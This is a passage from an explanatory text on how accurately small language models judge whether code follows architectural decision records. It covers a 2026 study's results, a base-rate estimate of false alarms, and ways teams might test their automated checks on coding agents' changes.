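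A larger study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), measured how accurate such judgements are. It collected 980 architectural decision records, short documents in which developers explain a design choice, from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, four small open models received the five most similar pieces of code and judged whether the code followed the decision, didn't follow it, or was insufficient to tell. On 305 decisions that people also judged, the models were right 83% to 91% of the time.

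The models did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, such as "only the data layer may use SQLAlchemy". They did worse when a decision depended on something outside the code. For 92 of the 305 decisions, at least one model was wrong. Of these 92, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, 24 were broad principles, and 16 concerned how parts of the system interact. Many of the deployment errors probably occurred because the researchers supplied only source code, and deployment settings are often in other files. Even the most accurate model, Marco-o1, recognised only 69% of the cases in which the code was insufficient.

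These scores may not carry over to a checker that runs on every change. A decision also counted as violated if the five pieces of code contained no sign of it, although the evidence could have been elsewhere in the project. Real violations are also much rarer in everyday changes than in this sample. Marco-o1's results correspond to finding 57 of 65 violations and wrongly reporting 4 of the other 240 decisions. Suppose it were equally accurate on 1,000 changes, of which three broke a rule, roughly the rate that Ghimire and Damian found for agent-assisted commits. It would report

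3 × 57/65 ≈ 2.6 real violations and 997 × 4/240 ≈ 16.6 false ones

so only about one report in seven would be right. An agent that had to act on all of them would mostly be changing code that was fine. ContextCov issues only warnings for rules that need judgement, and leaves the decision to a person.

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler adds that neither programs nor language models reliably detect when an agent has misunderstood its instructions or built something unnecessary. Böckeler also asks how a team should interpret checks that never report anything, since the code may be good or the checks too weak. A team could test its checks by planting violations in a copy of its own repository, as Wynter did, and counting how many the checks catch.
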